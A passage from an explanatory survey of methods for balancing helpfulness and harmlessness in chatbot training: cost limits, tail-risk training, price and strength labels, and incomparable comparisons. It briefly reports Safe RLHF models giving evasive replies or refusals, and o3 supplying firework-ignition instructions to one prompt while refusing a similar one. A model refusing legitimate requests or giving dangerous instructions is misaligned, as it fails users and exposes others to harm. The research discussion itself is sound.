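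Some methods let people choose the weights after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supports this by proving that a chatbot trained closely to one set of weights can be worse under another set than a system that selects answers afterwards using the new weights. Liang and colleagues train four versions of a chatbot to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. For the unhelpful and harmful versions, they swap the winners and losers in the labels. They subtract the unhelpful version's parameters from the helpful version's, and the harmful version's from the harmless version's. A user can then add the two differences to the original model in any proportion, within seconds. With equal proportions, the resulting chatbots were more helpful than those trained with Safe RLHF for all three language models, but less harmless for two. *Safe Inference-Time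 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the trade-off until the chatbot is in use, but doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. Single overall labels wouldn't let people choose the weights later, because they don't show which attribute decided each verdict.

### Weights and limits

A developer can choose how much helpfulness justifies a unit of harm by setting the weight directly, and then accept whatever average harm results. The alternative is to set a limit on average harm and have training find the weight that meets it.

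Suppose a chatbot receives only the medicine question, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weight of 2, it always gives answer B. With a limit of 0 on the average cost, the most helpful policy gives A and B half the time each.

Now suppose that half of the questions are about recipes, and that each recipe answer has a cost of −3. With a weight of 2, the chatbot still answers every medicine question with B. With the limit, it can answer them all with A, even though the dose is as dangerous as before, because the harmless recipes bring the average cost down to (1 − 3)/2, or −1, which is under the limit.

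A cost limit of 0 on each answer would rule out A in both cases, since A's cost is above 0. The developer could also set a separate limit on the average cost of answers to medical questions, though some medical questions are much more dangerous than others.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) propose something between a weight and a limit, which is to transform an answer's harmlessness score before adding it to the helpfulness score. In their best version, a negative harmlessness score counts double, and a positive score h becomes ln(h + 1), so extra harmlessness matters less and less once an answer is safe enough. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both answers total 1 before the transformation, but afterwards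 the first totals −2 and the second about 0.9.

A language model compared answers from a small chatbot trained this way with answers from one trained on the plain sum. It preferred the new chatbot for harmlessness in 75% of comparisons that weren't ties, and for helpfulness in 52%. The transformation acts on each answer separately, so giving harmless recipes in some answers doesn't make it acceptable to give a dangerous dose in another. But a very helpful answer can still make up for a moderately harmful one.

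### Rare severe harm

A limit on average cost has another weakness, because many slightly safer answers can offset a few terrible ones. Suppose one chatbot gives 100 answers, each with a cost of −0.9, and another gives 95 answers with a cost of −2 and five with a cost of 20. Both average −0.9, so both meet a limit of 0.

One response is to demand stronger evidence that the chatbot meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts that they kept out of training. They calculate

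average cost + t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of test answers and t depends on the confidence required. If the result is above the limit, the method returns no chatbot at all. At 90% confidence, it should return a chatbot that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time.

It had no failures in 30 trials with a small model, a result that would have about a 4% chance of occurring if the true failure rate were 10%. In a separate experiment with five limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though the researchers ran each only once. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, and the new method's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied.

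The guarantee covers only the average, and only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The chatbot with five terrible answers in 100 would pass. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 4.8, so with 4,000 test answers the formula gives −0.8, well below 0. More test answers would make the estimate of the average more certain, but wouldn't give the terrible answers more weight.

### Limiting the worst answers

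*Tail-risk* methods consider the worst outcomes separately from the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose one called RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. It compares the costs of the new chatbot's answers with those of the model from which training started:

1. Sample answers from both models and score them with the cost model.
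2. Sort each model's costs from lowest to highest.
3. Compare costs at the same rank, so that the new chatbot's worst answers are set against the old model's worst answers.
4. Wherever the new chatbot's cost is lower, multiply the improvement by a weight for that rank, and add up the results.
5. During training, raise the multiplier if the total is below a required amount, and lower it if the total is above.

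The weights determine how much the worst answers matter. If only the worst 5% have any weight, the method controls a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*, which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of answers. Suppose that the starting model gives 95 answers that cost 1 and five that cost 6. The two chatbots from the earlier example then compare as follows:

| | 100 answers at −0.9 | 95 answers at −2, five at 20 |
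|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% | −0.9 | 20 |
| RAD total with equal weights | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| RAD total with weight on the worst 5% only | 6.9 | 0 |

Only the steadier chatbot shows improvement when the weight is on the worst 5%. Equal weights give the dangerous one the higher total, because the formula counts improvements but ignores ranks where the new chatbot is worse. The researchers' guarantee therefore holds only if no such ranks remain. They say these ranks nearly disappear in practice by the end of training.

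The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with RAD and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. They also tested the chatbots on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Method | Answers rated safe by the cost model | HarmBench result against Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
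| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, weight on the worst answers only | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weight rising towards the worst answers | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

The version that considered only the worst answers had a lower cost on those answers than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and it was less often the more helpful of the two. Its small lead on HarmBench was within the variation between the three training runs. The version with gradually rising weights had a clearer lead and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. These results suggest the choice of weights matters, but the share of safe answers and the wins on HarmBench don't show how severe the remaining failures were.

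Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply a tail-risk measure at each word or part of a word the chatbot produces, instead of applying it to complete answers. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness than with Safe RLHF, which they found tended to produce evasive replies or refusals.

### What the cost scores measure

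None of these methods requires severity labels. RAD's cost model learned from comparisons of which answer was more harmful, and the word-by-word method also used comparisons. A high cost therefore reflects how consistently annotators agree, and an insult can get a similar cost to bomb instructions.

The "worst 5%" may then include many answers that are obviously but mildly harmful, and leave out some whose severe harm is harder to recognise. A tail-risk method can correct for averaging across answers, but it can't add information about severity that is missing from the labels. A developer could add some of it by training the cost model on the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

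Another problem with the high-confidence method is that the test can establish with high confidence that the average score is below 0, but the labels don't determine what a score of 0 means. This is because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues left out the terms for safe and unsafe marks that Dai and colleagues had included.

### A written policy and a product of scores

OpenAI combined the attributes differently in its safety training for GPT-5, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. Earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework material from a distance in reply to one prompt, but refused to give the same information in reply to a slightly more suspicious one.

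The newer method judges the answer. One reward model scores how well it follows a written safety policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The final reward is

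reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose that answer A in the medicine pair gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and B gets 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B, so B wins. A would win if its safety score were above 0.67, so a more helpful answer can still win despite a minor violation. But no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0, whereas it could in a rubric that adds and subtracts points.

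The policy determines what counts as unsafe, rather than an annotator's overall impression. For illicit activities, the main question is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, a chatbot may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not give detailed instructions. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the chatbot should refuse to give even general information. People still make the trade-off, but they make much of it when they write the policy.

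Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. They also report that its remaining failures were less severe and that it was more helpful. OpenAI has since released several newer models and may have changed the formula.

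Unlike a plain comparison, this safety score partly reflects severity. But it can't fall below 0, so a catastrophic answer gets the same reward as a useless one. Suppose one chatbot gets 0.93 on every answer, while another gets 0.95 on 99 answers out of 100 and 0 on the remaining one, which causes a disaster. The second chatbot has the higher average, 0.94, however severe the disaster is.

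## Recording how much better an answer is, or that it cannot be ranked

Some researchers want annotators to say how much better an answer is, because ordinary labels don't record the size of the difference. Others want annotators to be able to say that they can't rank two answers. These proposals would place opposite demands on an annotator who can't decide between the two painkiller answers. The first would require the annotator to say exactly how much better one answer is, while the second wouldn't require a choice at all.

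### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal labels can't always identify the chatbot a developer likes best. They ask annotators to rank the preferred answer first and enter the most they would willingly pay to get it instead of the other one.

If w is the price, the reward model learns by minimising

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

The gap between the scores should therefore match the price. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because its units mean the same thing everywhere. A $5 improvement to one answer is worth as much as $1 improvements to five others, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. To make different annotators' prices comparable, they divide each person's prices by their standard deviation. They prove that this method always finds the best available chatbot if there are enough prices and money has a constant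 value to people.

Prices could also solve the problem of rare harms. Suppose style A is 1 unit better than style B in 99 uses out of 100 and H units worse in the other, each unit is worth $1, and annotators price the results they see. The score gap that minimizes squared error is the average price, (99 − H)/100. If H is 1,000, A scores about 9 points below B, whereas ordinary preference labels put it 4.6 points above. But this works only if the harm appears in the data, and 50 labels have about a 60% chance of missing it. An annotator who typed three extra zeros by mistake would also affect the average as much as a real disaster.

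### Tests of the price labels

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five annotators, a mix of students and freelancers. The answers came from Anthropic's dataset and Arena. The annotators reported that judgements took 6% to 10% longer when they added a price to their choice. On a small set of pairs that several of them judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, which is typical of ordinary preference labels.

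The most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge each chatbot as a whole. Annotators first chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, then said which chatbot they preferred. With so few prompts, training on preference labels amounts to counting wins. Suppose one chatbot gives an answer worth $5 more on one prompt, and the other gives answers worth 20 cents more on each of the other two. The second chatbot wins two to one on preference labels, even though the first is ahead by $5 to 40 cents on price.

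Training on prices selected the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 such comparisons, and training on preference labels did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Training on prices gave an acceptable result in 44 of those and training on preference labels in 16, with ties counted as acceptable for both.

This is good evidence that the prices contained useful information, but it may overstate how much. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. Annotators who had just priced three improvements may also have added up those prices to reach an overall verdict, which would favour the price method.

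The researchers then trained a small chatbot, based on Mistral-7B, on each kind of data:

| Test | Trained on preference labels | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Only pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
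| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices did worse on style, which makes sense if annotators put low prices on better wording. Its lead elsewhere is less convincing because both models were close to chance on new pairs, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. The scores also depended heavily on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model trained on prices had a price-weighted score of 76% with β at 0.01, 57% at 0.1 and 28% at 0.25. It beat the other model on that measure each time, but changing β moved the score by much more than most of the leads.

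Recording how much better an answer is showed a clearer advantage in a simulation that treated an existing reward model's scores as the true values. The researchers gave one chatbot the exact differences in score between answers, and told another only which answer scored higher. The first achieved an average reward about 50% higher. This shows how much exact differences would help, but human annotators can't supply numbers that precise.

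### Objections to prices

The annotators stated prices but paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum reply that in earlier economic research, people's stated prices were not very different from what they paid when the money was real. But people in such studies usually price something they would receive or use. Under the instructions, annotators state what they would spend to get the cautious painkiller answer. An annotator who isn't planning an overdose gains nothing personally from that answer, and has to decide for themselves whether to include the benefit to a stranger.

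The assumption that money has a constant value is also doubtful for large harms. These annotators earned about $15 an hour and couldn't offer a sum that reflects the value of a life. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation reduces the effect of income, but it can remove real differences. If one annotator judges dangerous medical answers and another judges recipes, rescaling makes the typical medical improvement count about as much as the typical recipe improvement.

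Prices may also be insensitive to risk, as they were in the experiment on electric shocks. Annotators who price an answer's possible consequences could make the same mistake, and a reward model trained on their prices would learn it.

Finally, asking for a price assumes a common scale, and whether one exists is in dispute. Some annotators in the dataset used a reference improvement, worth 1 unit, instead of money, but they still had to measure every other improvement against it. Someone with no exchange rate between helpfulness and harm would have to invent a number, which would look the same in the data as the other annotators' numbers.

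### Ratings and rankings of strength

Annotators can also describe the size of a difference in words such as "slightly better" or "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds such ratings, with written reasons, to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. The annotators' original ratings had an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings of each pair. This removes careless answers, but it could also remove evidence that annotators disagree. If three annotators find A slightly better and two find it much worse, the average records only the slight preference for A.

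A simple way to use such ratings is to count each strong preference several times. Suppose 90 annotators slightly prefer the cautious painkiller answer and 10 strongly prefer the informative one. If each strong preference counts three times, the split becomes 90 to 30, and the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1. This helps less with rare harms, because the scale has a maximum. In the rare-harm example, the 99 slight preferences for A would outweigh a single strong preference for B by 33 to 1, whether the harm was 100 or a million times as large as the usual benefit.

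The strength of preference people report gives some indication of how settled that preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, in which ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the cases where they had called it slightly better. The other cases weren't all reversals, because participants could also switch to "about the same". The researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out many of the hardest choices. The remaining differences may still be unimportant, because people can be just as consistent about trivial ones.

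Kaufmann and colleagues note that asking for strength takes extra work and that people can find it hard to judge their own preferences. Their method needs only the order of the strengths. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, usually within one annotator's work, since two people may mean different things by "slightly". If an annotator made two comparisons and the score gaps are g₁ and g₂, the probability that the first shows the stronger preference is

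exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with no gap, which always ranks last. With one real comparison, the formula becomes exp(g₁)/(exp(g₁) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Under certain assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine a cardinal scale, apart from its zero point and unit. For example, if someone finds the improvement from Z to Y exactly as large as that from Y to X, then Y must be halfway between Z and X on the scale.

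A developer could also ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does this, but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of people. Under its instructions, a preference is strong if one answer is "clearly better" than the other. Even a trivial improvement can be clear, so a developer who wants to know which improvement matters more would have to ask that question instead.

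### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparisons across prompts could help to set the level of the scores, which ordinary preference labels leave undetermined. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of two answers to different prompts answered its own prompt better. In one example, a person asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the chatbot suggested that the cause was dry skin and recommended a bath. Another person asked for chilli recipes, and the chatbot said it had no experience of cooking. Each answer had lost to another answer to the same prompt, but annotators preferred the advice about the dog.

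When both answers had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators chose one 71% of the time and called them equal 29%. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the loser in 19% of cases and called the two equal in 28%. Bansal and colleagues found this surprising, but annotators could make these choices without contradicting themselves, because the winner of a comparison between two bad answers can easily be worse than the loser of a comparison between two good ones.

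People agreed somewhat less when comparing responses to different prompts than responses to the same prompt. Agreement was 62% for summaries of different Reddit posts and 69% for summaries of the same post. For helpfulness questions, it was 68.8% across different prompts and 70.1% for the same prompt.

Bansal and colleagues also trained chatbots on these comparisons, using labels from ChatGPT. Adding comparisons across prompts raised the win rate against reference answers by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 points for helpfulness, compared with DPO. The combined dataset was twice as large, but the gain on summaries was still 4.2 points when the researchers kept the size the same. ChatGPT both labeled the comparisons and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's own preferences.

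These comparisons show which answer is better for its prompt, but not which prompt matters more. A perfect recipe may answer its question better than a decent reply to a medical emergency, but improving the medical reply could do far more good. Bansal and colleagues also expect the method to struggle when the prompts are very different, such as one about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. The first needs a helpful answer and the second a cautious one, so annotators again have to compare outcomes of different kinds.

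Another way to set the level of the scores is to combine comparisons with a few ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 art experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. The experts agreed more on the rankings from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on those from ratings (0.697). But comparisons alone didn't determine the scores. Two standard methods of converting them to a scale from 1 to 5 gave results that differed by an average of 0.28 points. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers held some paintings at scores on which the experts had closely agreed. A similar set of reference answers might help a reward model tell good answers from bad ones, if annotators can agree on their ratings.

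### Letting annotators decline to rank

Some people in the money and gift-card experiments left pairs unranked when they could, which suggests that annotators might do the same. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a way to learn from such responses. For each pair, a person can say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

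The model gives each option a separate score on each attribute. Let h be answer A's lead over answer B on helpfulness and s its lead on harmlessness, with a negative number if B is ahead. Each response then gets a weight:

- A is better: exp((h + s)/2)
- B is better: exp(−(h + s)/2)
- Equally good: exp(a)
- Incomparable: exp(b + c × |h − s|/√2)

The chance of each response is its share of the total weight. The numbers a and b set how readily the person says "equally good" or "incomparable", and c sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. The table below gives the chances for the values that Drago and colleagues used in a simulation (a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5). The last column shows what a Bradley–Terry model would predict if its single score were the sum of the two attributes.

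| A's lead on helpfulness and harmlessness | A is better | B is better | Equally good | Incomparable | Bradley–Terry share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% | 98% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry model treats the first and last pairs alike. With four responses, the developer can tell a pair of very similar answers from a pair whose answers differ sharply in opposite ways.

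The model still uses a common scale when a person does choose between the answers. The odds then depend on h + s, so one answer's lead on one attribute offsets an equal lead for the other answer on the second attribute. The units of the two scores therefore determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in the other.

Drago and colleagues prove that when there are two attributes, these responses determine both sets of scores, except for the size of the conflict between them and which attribute each set measures. A developer would have to inspect the scores to find out which set measures helpfulness. The proof assumes that the developer knows how many attributes there are and has enough varied comparisons.

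With three or more attributes, infinitely many sets of scores fit the responses equally well, because the chances depend only on the sum of A's leads and their spread. Leads of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as about 1.73, −1.73 and 0, so one such comparison can't show whether the third attribute matters. More comparisons don't remove the ambiguity, because the same kind of change can apply to all of them at once. With four or more attributes, no value of c lets the model both detect every extreme conflict and always favour an answer that is better on everything.

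The researchers also prove that training is harder. The loss for any model that responds sensibly to extreme conflicts can have several low points, so training may stop at one that isn't the lowest. They give a method that avoids this for two attributes, but not for three.

Their only test was a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, with no people or chatbot answers involved. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of paths, using the same formula that the researchers then fitted to its responses. With two goals, reaching a target and staying near the top row, the method recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the general pattern of the reward for staying near the top. When a third goal, avoiding obstacles, was added, the method included part of the obstacle penalty in the other scores, as the theory predicts.

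### What developers lose by discarding these pairs

Many developers discard both ties and incomparable pairs, but the two carry different information. A tie shows that the two answers' scores should be close. If annotators often find a long answer and a short one equally good, those ties can stop a reward model from learning that longer answers are better. Drago and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, and included them without harming the results.

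An incomparable pair shows where attributes conflict. If the developer discards it, the reward model still scores both answers, based on easier pairs. If the two answers in most of those pairs were equally safe, and annotators therefore chose the more helpful one, the reward model might score the informative painkiller answer far above the cautious one, even though annotators had refused to rank them. Recording the pair as a tie would avoid the large gap, but would wrongly imply that any small improvement to one answer should make it the better one. The developer could instead keep a list of such pairs and write a policy for them.

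Annotators may press a button for declining to choose because the prompt is unclear, because they lack a fact or because they want to finish sooner. Drago and colleagues' model covers only declining caused by conflict between attributes. Payments like those in the gift-card experiment require choices among prizes, but a developer could still ask annotators why they declined. The developer would need to respond differently to an annotator who needs to know who is asking than to one who knows enough and still can't choose.

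Annotators could also combine the two proposals by giving a range of prices. Someone might value the informative answer over the cautious one at anything from −$3 to $5. Since the range includes zero, the pair is unranked. If adding the poison line's phone number to the informative answer is worth $1, the range becomes −$2 to $6, which still leaves the pair unranked. Such a label would show roughly how much is at stake without making annotators invent an exact figure. It would take longer, and nobody appears to have tried it on chatbot answers.

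### Revealing a preference or creating one

Both proposals change the question, and its wording can change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to change answers this way in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

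People can judge such paths by at least two rules. Suppose one path uses three moves to collect a coin in the wrong direction and scores −2, while another uses three moves to approach the goal and scores −3. The first is better by points earned so far, but the second is better by the quality of its decisions. A reward model trained on the assumption that people follow one rule will learn the wrong rewards if they follow the other.

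The researchers tried three ways to make people follow a particular rule:

- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people in each group saw each path's score under one of the rules, or no score. Their choices moved significantly towards whichever rule the researchers showed.
- **Training.** Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the rules, or received no such training. Both kinds of training worked in the same game. When people moved to a new game, only the training on points earned still had a significant effect.
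- **Changing the question.** Nine people in each group answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes changed choices significantly.

In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the expected results. Instead, the question significantly moved their choices towards the rule about good decisions. A developer therefore can't assume a new question will have the intended effect. The researchers also left out all "can't tell" responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether training helps people who can't rank two options.

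Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how participants expressed their preferences, not what participants valued. That claim is reasonable for this game because participants had learned how many points everything was worth. The two rules also provide different information. The researchers point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Similarly, judging an answer by its results can lead to a different verdict than judging it by its prospects.

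Annotators who weigh helpfulness against harm have no table of points. Training that includes examples of how much risk is acceptable may give them an exchange rate between the two that they didn't have before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that preference labels are more like answers to a survey than observations of a stable preference.

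A developer could test which of these is happening by training two groups of annotators with examples that imply different exchange rates, then giving both groups new pairs with no guidance. If training only helps people express a preference they already have, the groups' choices should be similar. If each group follows the rate in its examples, the training has probably created the preference, or taught people to apply the developer's. Such labels could still be useful to a developer who wants annotators to apply a written policy consistently, but they wouldn't be evidence that people independently support that policy.
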